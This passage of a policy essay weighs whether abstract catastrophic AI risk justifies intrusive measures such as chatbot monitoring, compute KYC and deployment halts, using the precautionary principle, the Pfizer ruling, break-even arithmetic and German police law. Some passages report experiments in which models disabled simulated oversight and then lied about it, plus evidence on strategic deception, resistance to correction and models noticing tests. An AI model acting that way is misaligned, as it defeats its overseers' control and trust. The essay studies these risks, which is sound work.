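# Specific and abstract risk as grounds for intrusive AI safety measures

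## The three measures and the two kinds of reason for them

Companies and governments use many measures to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Most place little burden on the public. A few are intrusive, meaning that they restrict the privacy, liberty or trade of people who pose no threat. Three intrusive measures come up repeatedly in debates on AI policy: reading users' conversations with chatbots, checking the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and stopping the release of a model. Do such measures need evidence of a particular threat, or can a general argument about catastrophic risk justify them?

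Suppose a chatbot user writes that he will attack a named person on a named date. Reading his other messages and calling the police is easy to justify. Now suppose a company is about to release a model with more knowledge of biology than its predecessors, and someone might use it to build a weapon. Nobody can say who would do it, when, or whether the model's help would make the difference. The company has no suspect to report, but the harm could be thousands of times larger than in the first case.

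### What the measures involve

Conversation monitoring begins with automated systems that analyse what users write and how they behave, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes practice at the company behind ChatGPT. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context, together with the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police on its own initiative, a step known as a referral. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, the means or the timing. The automated scan is a general measure because it covers every user, whereas staff read only the conversations that the software flags, and fewer still lead to a referral. Users can appeal a ban, and the company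 reverses it if the appeal succeeds, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. But the company cannot undo having read a conversation, and it no longer controls what happens once the police have a user's name.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to verify who its customers are, keep records and act on warning signs. Banks have long followed such rules to guard against money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes the same for companies that rent out compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The scheme would apply above a threshold measured in total computing operations. A customer nearing it would provide proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the home addresses and identity numbers of its owners, and would outline what the computing is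 for. The provider would watch for changes in use and report anyone who fits a government-defined "high-risk" profile. It would not need to see code or data, since it already tracks chip-hours for billing.

Who bears the burden of a KYC rule depends on its compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost they put at $50 million, so that the rule would cover a handful of models at first and more as training runs grew. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also limits its scheme to frontier models, the most capable of their time, and contrasts this with proposed US rules on identifying foreign cloud customers regardless of what they compute. A stricter proposal, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would have providers refuse above-threshold compute to anyone they have not verified. Providers can cut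 off access at any moment and restore it just as quickly, whereas chips can't be recalled once exported. But if the home addresses and identity numbers in KYC records leak, the loss of privacy is permanent.

A deployment halt delays, suspends or withdraws a model's release, either by the developer's decision or by government order. It requires no surveillance, but it denies the model to every harmless user along with the dangerous few, and the developer loses revenue and time. A halt is simple to end, though the lost time cannot be recovered. Releasing the model may be harder to reverse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone may download. Developers can also release a model with extra safeguards instead of halting it, as several companies did in 2025 after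 testing could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Five questions about a risk

Technical standards describe a risk by its sources, the events that may follow, their consequences and their likelihood, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, adopts that definition. For comparing the reasons behind intrusive measures, five questions are more useful:

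1. Who or what is the source of the harm?
2. When would it happen?
3. By what mechanism?
4. How likely is it?
5. What kind of evidence supports the claim: an incident, a test result, a model of the mechanism, or an argument?

A specific risk is one for which there is evidence about an identified person, model, event or mechanism. An abstract risk is one that people infer from the general features of a technology or a class of cases, with no particular threat in view. (German police law draws a related line between concrete and abstract danger.)

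Many risks are specific in one respect and abstract in another. Chin complains that writers on human extinction from AI have mostly been vague, and instead maps pathways from hazard to harm. In the weapons pathway, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a chemical or biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This pathway is fairly specific about the mechanism but entirely abstract about the culprit and the date. A user who writes that "something big" will happen on Friday presents a risk with a source and a date but no mechanism.

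The question about evidence needs the most care, because people often count only harm that has already happened. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases. They note that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That example somewhat favours their case, because a model of the mechanism is about as reliable as the science behind it, and physicists understand fission far better than anyone understands a frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature.

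### Specific does not mean likely, grave or certain

A named threat may be unlikely to be carried out, even when an attack by some unidentified user is nearly certain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a hundred users who name a target and a date would go through with the attack. Suppose also that the service has 100 million users, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. There is nothing to report about any one of these users, but the expected number of attackers is ten, and the chance of at least one, if users act independently, is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000,000, or about 99.995 per cent. The named threat identifies a particular person to act on, who is 100,000 times as likely to attack as the average user.

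This arithmetic is counterintuitive. In mock-jury experiments, people are less willing to find against a defendant on bare statistics than on evidence about the case itself, even when the probability of guilt is the same. That reluctance may be sound when deciding whether to punish someone, but it is a poor guide to the size of a risk.

Severity also varies independently of specificity. A credible threat to kill one person on a stated date is about as specific as a risk can be, and it puts one life at stake. The general risk that chatbots sometimes invent facts is abstract, and the harm in any given conversation is usually small. The general risk that a model might help start a pandemic is just as abstract, but the harm would be enormous.

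Certainty is how well supported an estimate is, whatever its size. For example, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent from advanced AI at 10 per cent or more. That is a high probability for such an outcome, but Tokson also calls the figure a best guess, so its certainty is low.

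Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate the two in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 empirical studies on whether each measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole capability and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and does not mean "unlikely".

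### Catastrophic risk and its main routes

Chin uses "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risk, which threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, is the extreme case. Discussion of frontier models focuses mainly on three routes to catastrophe.

The first risk is that a model gives an attacker knowledge about weapons that they would otherwise lack. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it is hard to say how much material obstacles still hold attackers back. The second risk, cyberattack, is better documented. Criminal and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The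 third risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term both for people passively ceding control and for systems actively undermining it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The Singapore document, published in August, repeated this judgement and added that evidence of capabilities for undermining control was growing.

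The three measures vary in how useful they are against the three routes. A weapon or a cyberattack usually has a person behind it, whom monitoring or an identity check might find. In the active form of loss of control, the source is the model itself, and knowing who rented the computers reveals little about how the model will behave. As an exception, Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that requiring customers to be real legal entities could stop a runaway AI system from renting compute for itself. A deployment halt can help against all three routes because it acts on the model, but it does nothing about what a model might do inside the company that built it.

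### Four cases

The table sets four typical grounds for action against the five questions.

| Ground for action | Source | When | Mechanism | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written threat | One account, usually one person | On a stated date | Stated, or open to a fair guess | Unknown, possibly low | An incident: the message |
| A failed safety test | One model; its future misuser is unknown | Any time after release | The capability under test | Unknown | A test result |
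| A training run above a compute threshold | One customer and one run | No date of harm | None in particular | Unknown | An argument from scale |
| A general claim that advanced AI may escape control | Some future system | Unknown | Resource-seeking and resistance to correction | Experts disagree widely | An argument, with some laboratory support |

The written threat is solid evidence that somebody wrote it but much weaker evidence that they intend violence, since people also write about violence in fiction, in anger or out of fear.

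"Failed safety test" can mean two things, which policy documents tend not to distinguish. In the first case, the test demonstrates a dangerous behaviour, which is evidence of a hazard, at least under laboratory conditions. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In the second case, the test fails to rule out a danger, as with the biological-weapons tests of 2025. Much of the dispute over deployment halts is about how much this lack of reassurance should count.

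Compute KYC can easily blur the difference between identifying a customer and having evidence against that customer. In the case of the training run, the provider may know the company's name, its owners' addresses and the hour the run began, and still have no reason to suspect anyone. The trigger, meaning the finding that someone must make before using the measure, is that the run passes a computation threshold. Egan and Heim defend this trigger on the ground that more computation typically brings more capability, though they concede that some smaller models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Nationality can also serve as a trigger without any suspicion of the particular customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a US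 rule of November 2026, the need for a chip licence depends on how much compute a data centre provides to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries.

The argument that AI systems could escape control starts from the premise that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more resources, keeps running and avoids interference. A sufficiently capable system whose goal differs from what its developers intended therefore has a reason to resist correction. Uuk and colleagues looked for experimental signs of eight properties that would make this possible, and gave none their highest grade. They rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", found the evidence on self-replication contradictory, and judged that the evidence on situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned slightly against. Bengio and colleagues interpret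 the evidence on situational awareness differently and report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The two groups disagree partly because self-knowledge is hard to distinguish from memorised text. Uuk and colleagues' grades also cover only systems available up to mid-2025, so they may be out of date.

Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to produce realistic, specific evidence about the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a model would escape involves giving it a real chance to do so.

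### The two positions

One camp holds that costly measures need strong evidence of the danger they address. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) opposes this view and collects statements of it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California insisted on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado would wait until researchers understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Some in this camp add that the benefits of AI are concrete while the catastrophes are "speculative and remote", as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises their view.

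The opposing side holds that general arguments can be enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. Tokson contends that policymakers have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities, and that a non-trivial chance of catastrophe can likewise justify regulating AI. Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to measure or has never happened before, and delays the rules that would reveal better evidence.

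Much of this dispute has been about duties on developers, such as those in SB 1047. Monitoring conversations and identifying customers burden users and customers instead. Someone could therefore consistently accept a general argument for making a company test its models, but require a much stronger justification before the company reads its users' conversations.

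## The precautionary principle: acting before the threat is shown

Long before AI, governments had to choose between waiting for evidence and acting on suspicion, mostly over chemicals, food and the climate. Many adopted some form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), variations on the idea appeared in at least fourteen international documents by the early 2000s. These versions differ widely in how much they require regulators to do.

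### Weak and strong versions

The usual reference for the weak version is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". They can still decline to act because the damage would be minor, the measure would cost too much or the evidence is very thin.

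The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for applying the principle. Before officials invoke it, they must identify a potentially dangerous effect and obtain a scientific evaluation of it, as complete as the data allow. If the evaluation cannot settle how large the risk is, politicians decide what level of risk society should accept. They may fund research, warn the public, impose a ban or do nothing. Any measure must not aim at zero risk, and it must be proportionate, treat comparable cases alike, follow an examination of costs and benefits, and remain open to revision as the science improves.

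Some of this guidance suits a new technology well. Officials should take a minority scientific view into account if the scientists who hold it are credible. They should also consider harm that would appear only in ten or twenty years, because the time to reduce it is when the exposure happens. But the European Commission had in mind the environment and the health of people, animals and plants. In those areas a precaution usually restricts a product, whereas an identity check or a scan of private messages restricts people.

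Strong versions of the principle require much less evidence. At a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, a group of mostly environmentalists dropped the condition that the threatened harm be serious and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Delegates at a European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop the activity.

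Sunstein considers the weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible, almost a truism, and the strong ones useless because they rule out every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. A government that halts an AI model because it might help someone build a weapon also delays any vaccine research the model would have sped up. If a possible danger to health is enough to forbid an action, the government may neither allow the model nor halt it.

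He thinks people overlook this because they look at only one of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, fear whatever comes easily to mind, and neglect how unlikely it is. With conversation monitoring, it is easier to picture an attack that a scan might have stopped than the people who no longer ask a chatbot about an illness because a stranger may read the question.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has a good answer to the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. In his account, anyone using the principle must specify three things: how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution follows. They must then apply the same rule to the precaution. If the bare possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a measure, and the measure might itself lead to a catastrophe, the rule both requires and forbids it, so the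 standard of evidence has to be higher. A duty to test models before release passes this check easily, but large-scale surveillance has trouble with it because there is ample historical evidence of governments turning surveillance on their opponents. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers the least burdensome.

Sunstein also suggests making the weak version more exact by matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might support further research, somewhat stronger evidence might support a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might support regulatory controls. Intrusive measures would come near the top of that scale.

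### What evidence was enough in Pfizer

The leading European judgment on the minimum evidence needed for a precautionary measure is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in September 2002. For years farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed up growth. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, banned four of these additives because doctors used the same or related drugs to treat people. The Council feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to humans. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four additives, sued to annul the ban.

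The Council had mixed evidence, as Segnana recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002). A Danish veterinary laboratory had warned that virginiamycin in feed could make bacteria resistant to a whole class of antibiotics, but it conceded that Danish doctors did not yet use that class, so there was no acute threat to public health. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passes from livestock before anyone attempted a full risk assessment. Within days Denmark submitted another study, on live rats, as evidence that resistance could be transferred, and the committee replied that it contained nothing new. But several expert bodies, including the World Health Organization, had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop adding antibiotics to feed, either immediately or gradually, according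 to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

The Council had a named product, a plausible mechanism, some laboratory support and competent scientists who disagreed. It had no proof that the additive had caused resistance in humans and no estimate of how often this would happen. In terms of the five questions about a risk, the source and mechanism were specific, but the date, victims and likelihood were unknown.

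The court upheld the ban. The judges held that regulators need not wait until a risk's "reality and seriousness" are fully apparent, but may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, one founded on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible. The Council could overrule its scientific committee, because deciding what risk is acceptable is a political task, but its reasons had to be at least as scientific as the committee's. Otherwise, the judges looked only for manifest errors.

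A companion case concerned another of the four drugs, bacitracin zinc. The Council had banned it without consulting the committee, based on research into other antibiotics of the same class. The court accepted that too, Times Higher Education reports. By the same reasoning, a regulator might treat dangerous test results from one frontier model as grounds for precautions against the next. The strength of the analogy depends on how alike the two models are, and biologists know far more about what antibiotics of the same class have in common than anyone knows about what frontier models do.

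By this standard, the danger that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is probably more than hypothetical, because testers have examined the mechanism, even though nobody knows how often it would lead to an attack. The case of loss of control is less clear, because the experiments Uuk and colleagues graded go beyond conjecture but received low grades. *Pfizer* is a weaker guide to surveillance, because the company lost only sales of a growth promoter and the court allowed EU institutions wide discretion over farm policy. A regulator who wants to read private messages must also show that nothing less intrusive would be enough.

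### The argument from catastrophe

The argument that a general risk of catastrophe can justify an intrusive measure has five premises:

1. The harm would be irreversible.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Waiting for evidence may mean waiting too long.
4. The measure lowers the risk.
5. The cost of the measure is small by comparison.

Despite his criticism of strong precaution, Sunstein defends a principle of this kind. He wrote in 2003 that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention and a lot of money. The expected loss is one life, which US agencies value at somewhat over $10 million, so a simple expected-value calculation supports spending millions, not billions. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives reasons for going further when the worst case is catastrophic: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected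 value of enormous losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

"Irreversible" needs a precise definition because, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, any loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards. Economists use the concept to explain why flexibility is worth paying for when the future is uncertain. In that sense precautions can be irreversible too, since a government that has built a system for monitoring conversations may never dismantle it. Defenders of precaution can reply that the harms differ enormously in scale, because a society can repeal excessive regulation but cannot recover from extinction. This reply works well for a deployment halt but less well for surveillance, which a government can use to keep itself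 in office.

Waiting has value because evidence accumulates and early rules may target the wrong danger. Most technologies have also given warning through small accidents before large ones. AI may leave less room to learn from mistakes, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model and the first engineered pandemic could itself be the catastrophe. Politicians also tend to postpone costs, so they are more likely to act too late than too early. Still, if the worry is that evidence will arrive too late, the obvious first step is to gather it faster through testing and incident reporting, which burden developers but don't intrude on users' conversations.

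Someone who wants to avoid a scan can run an open-weight model on his own computer, and a customer who fails an identity check can look for a provider abroad. Halting one company's model does little if a rival releases a similar one the next month. But a measure can reduce risk without stopping everyone. The least competent attackers may be the ones who most need a chatbot's help, and they are also the least likely to find a way around the controls. Some reduction in risk is therefore plausible, though this reasoning doesn't show how large it would be.

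**Cost.** Almost any budget looks small compared with several million deaths, but intrusive measures also burden millions of people who pose no threat, and much of that burden is not financial. A government that accepts a small intrusion for each of fifty abstract risks ends up with a large one that it never chose. Careful design can reduce the burden, for example by deleting whatever an automated scan does not flag. Whether the remaining burden is small enough depends on the probability, which is the most disputed of the five.

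### A break-even calculation

A short formula connects the premises about probability, effectiveness and cost. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *r* the share of the risk that the measure would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (*L*), the same order of magnitude as the output the world lost to Covid-19. A measure that costs $1 billion (*C*) would remove 10 per cent of the risk (*r*). The break-even probability of the catastrophe is then *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*), or $1 billion divided by $1 trillion, which is 0.1 per cent.

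If *p* is 0.001 per cent, the measure buys $10 million worth of expected protection for $1 billion, wasting 99 cents of every dollar. If *p* is 10 per cent, the protection is worth $100 billion, and refusing to pay for it would be reckless. People who have thought seriously about AI hold views across this whole range, so the formula alone doesn't settle the decision.

The value of *r* is just as uncertain. Nobody has measured what share of biological attacks an identity check on cloud customers would prevent, and catastrophic attacks are too rare for anyone to measure it directly. The table shows the expected benefit for several values of *p* and *r*, with the loss still at $10 trillion. The check costs $1 billion, so any entry above that figure favours acting.

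| Probability of catastrophe | Removes 0.1% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

Even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent should reject a billion-dollar measure that removes less than a thousandth of that risk. *r* can also be negative. If monitoring drives would-be attackers to models that run on their own machines, the police may lose leads.

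The other two quantities, the cost and the loss, are less certain than they look. Suppose the $1 billion pays for scanning a service with a billion users, or $1 each. If the average user would give $10 to avoid the scan, the true cost is $11 billion and the break-even probability rises to 1.1 per cent. The $10 trillion loss, however, is far too low for human extinction. With a loss of $1,000 trillion, which is less than ten years of world output, the original break-even probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent.

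Probability and cost must also cover the same period. The 10 per cent survey figure for extinction that Tokson cites has no time limit. Spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 0.1 per cent a year, which is the figure to compare with a yearly budget.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They reasoned that a forecaster could base such an estimate on past cases, a tested theory or personal judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, and no tested theory explains how it would, so only personal judgement remains, and it varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38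 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold, as Tokson quotes them, that the state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a massive share of existing law. He also argues that history offers some guide to the risk of extinction. In an extinction scenario, he says, someone builds AI that surpasses people in general ability, the AI fails to share human goals, and it then displaces humanity. Each of these three steps has partial precedents. AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, one system trained to sort data deleted the data instead, and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three together.

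Multiplying the three chances compounds the uncertainty, though. If each could lie between 5 and 50 per cent, their product could lie between 0.0125 and 12.5 per cent, a thousandfold range that includes both forecasts from the tournament. The precedents are also loose analogies. People wiped out other species largely by hunting them and taking their land, and it is unclear what this implies about software.

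Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such uncertain estimates cannot settle whether a burdensome measure is worth having. But a government that ignores a risk because nobody can quantify it is in effect setting *p* to zero, which is also a controversial belief. Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Many safety tests and security rules fit that description, since they also catch ordinary faults. Reading millions of conversations to find a bioterrorist fits it less well, because if there are no bioterrorists, users lose their privacy for very little benefit. The principle about legitimacy also applies more strongly to this monitoring than to a testing duty, because the burden falls on private citizens who may reasonably reject the forecast.

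### Deciding without probabilities

Some philosophers would leave *p* out altogether. Decision theory works best when people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes precaution as, among other things, a possible rule for cases where they cannot. The best-known rule of this kind is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson applies maximin to AI and concludes that precautionary regulation is better than waiting.

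Anyone who always followed maximin would never cross a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits it to cases that meet three conditions. The decision-makers must have little reliable information about probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. And the alternatives to that option must include realistic outcomes that they could not accept.

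The dispute over extinction estimates suggests that AI meets the condition about probabilities. The condition about gains is much more doubtful, because a patient waiting for a new drug cares a great deal about AI's possible benefits to medicine. The word "guarantees" raises another difficulty. A measure that removes 10 per cent of a risk still leaves catastrophe possible, so the worst outcome with the measure is a catastrophe plus the measure's burdens, while the worst outcome without it is the catastrophe alone. Strictly applied, maximin therefore favours doing nothing unless a measure eliminates the worst case, and none of the three intrusive measures comes close to that.

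Tokson avoids this result by requiring only that regulation "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk". This requirement is reasonable, but it reintroduces the probabilities. A regulator needs at least a rough idea of *p* to know whether a risk is meaningful, and of *r* to know whether the measure reduces it enough to matter.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disagrees with Gardiner on other grounds. It compares precaution to navigation, where sailors rely on a handful of separate practices that no one can rank from weak to strong, and concludes that precaution has no single underlying principle. If that is right, a regulator would do better to ask what has worked against similar dangers than to look for the correct general rule.

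### Pascal's mugging

The formula *p* × *r* × *L* has a well-known weakness at the extremes, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. The passer-by thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. The stranger then keeps raising the promised sum until the expected gain exceeds the contents of the wallet, however small the chance that he is honest. Judged by expected value, the passer-by should hand it over, but almost everyone agrees that this would be foolish.

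Arguments about extinction can take the same form. Suppose that extinction would prevent ten quadrillion future lives. A measure that removes 10 per cent of a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then save a million lives on average, which would justify almost any intrusion. The same calculation would also justify the opposite measure, because a model halted as a precaution might have prevented a deadly pandemic. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar objection to the precautionary principle in 2002. He argued that a bare possibility of catastrophe cannot be enough to justify a precaution, because the precaution might itself cause a catastrophe.

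One solution is to cap the loss. If *L* is fixed at $10 trillion, removing 10 per cent of a one-in-a-billion chance is worth only $1,000, so the mugger's argument fails. But a cap implies that beyond some point additional deaths do not matter, which few people believe. Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but nobody has found a principled way to set it. The rule in *Pfizer* avoids both problems because it screens out claims that lack scientific support, regardless of the numbers attached to them.

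Acting on an estimated risk of 1 or 10 per cent is not a case of Pascal's mugging, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The objection is fair when an advocate fails to defend an estimate of 1 per cent and then argues that one in a billion would justify the same measures.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the fullest case for justifying surveillance by an abstract risk. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial, and some have been mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. To show that the urn might contain one, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. Making them turned out to be hard, but nobody could have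 known that beforehand.

Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no authority can solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would choose mass destruction. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

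The hypothesis explains why targeted measures might not be enough. If, for illustration, one person in a million would use an easily made nuclear weapon, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 potential attackers. Police who waited for evidence against each of them would have to find nearly all of them in time. Bostrom therefore sketches a general measure, a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would classify what the wearer was doing, and officers would look at whatever it flagged. This design is much like today's monitoring of chatbot conversations. He calculates that the panopticon would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

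Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He counts the hypothesis as one reason to build the panopticon, to be weighed against reasons against it such as the danger of tyranny, and he does not conclude that the world should build it.

There are good reasons to doubt even that limited claim. Destructive means have been available for decades, yet mass destruction by individuals remains very rare. Perhaps few people want it, those few tend to be incompetent, or it is harder than it looks. Bostrom can answer that this record covers only technologies already invented. Narrower controls are also possible, such as restricting materials, limiting the publication of dangerous research or screening the people who work with it. They would fail against a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home, but that weapon is Bostrom's hypothetical, and there is no evidence that such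 a technology exists. Frontier models are currently far from it, since training one takes a great deal of computing power from a small number of suppliers. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities would come much closer, because anyone could copy it. That is a reason to be careful about releasing such a model, which would be far less intrusive than watching everyone who might download it.

The price of $140 a head also leaves out most of what people would object to. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that surveillance inclines people "to the mainstream and the boring", because new and unpopular ideas need privacy to develop. The officers of a worldwide system could use it to suppress any opposition to themselves, and a mass murderer would have a strong reason to try to join them. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government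 will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His figure is as much a guess as the estimates for AI. But Bostrom himself classes permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so anyone who applies the break-even formula to the panopticon has to include the risk that it would lead to one.

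## Proportionality: when a general danger can justify a general intrusion

The break-even formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large enough catastrophe can outweigh any intrusion on people who have done nothing wrong. In Germany and the European Union, judges who review surveillance laws apply a more demanding test called proportionality, and a measure must pass all four of its steps. The measure must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve it equally well. Finally, judges weigh the burden on people's rights against the protection gained.

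Suppose a government orders every chatbot company to scan all conversations for signs of a planned biological attack. The aim is legitimate whether or not anyone has found an attacker. The suitability test is also easy to meet because the scan only has to help somewhat, although engineers cannot build a useful scan without some idea of what an attacker would write.

The government can show necessity more easily when it has no suspect. Police who know who is planning an attack can watch that person and leave everyone else alone, but without a suspect, no targeted measure would be as effective, so scanning everyone looks necessary. The last step, balancing, is therefore the main protection for people whom nobody suspects, and it is where courts have insisted on evidence of a particular danger.

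### Three kinds of danger in German law

German police law distinguishes between specific and general threats more exactly than most. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) restates the traditional definition of a concrete danger (*konkrete Gefahr*, or "specific danger" in the court's translation). Such a danger exists when, in the individual case, events are sufficiently likely to harm a protected interest within the foreseeable future if nobody intervenes.

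An abstract danger (*abstrakte Gefahr*) is a type of situation that tends to produce concrete dangers. A town may ban campfires in dry woodland because such fires often spread, without identifying any particular camper as a danger. An officer may order one camper to put out his fire only if that fire poses a concrete danger.

An abstract danger is more general than a specific one, but it needs just as firm a factual basis. In 2002 the Federal Administrative Court struck down parts of Lower Saxony's regulation on dangerous dogs because experts disagreed about whether breed alone makes a dog dangerous. The state's officials therefore had only a suspicion of danger, which is enough for a parliament to legislate but not for officials to regulate under their general powers. An abstract risk can thus fall well short of an abstract danger. German law would probably treat the argument that AI may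 escape human control as a suspicion of danger, since experts disagree about that too.

An impending danger (*drohende Gefahr*) is the stage before a concrete danger. Specific facts point to a threat to something exceptionally important, such as human life, but nobody can yet foresee how events would lead to the harm.

### The search for sleepers after September 11

Some of the September 11 attackers had lived in Germany, and the police feared that other "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike, were still there. In October 2001 a court in Düsseldorf ordered universities, residents' registration offices and the national register of foreigners to hand over data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983. The police in North Rhine-Westphalia received about 5.2 million records. They searched these for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students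 and were born in, or citizens of, a listed country with a Muslim majority. About 11,000 records matched, or 0.2 per cent, and the police deleted the rest.

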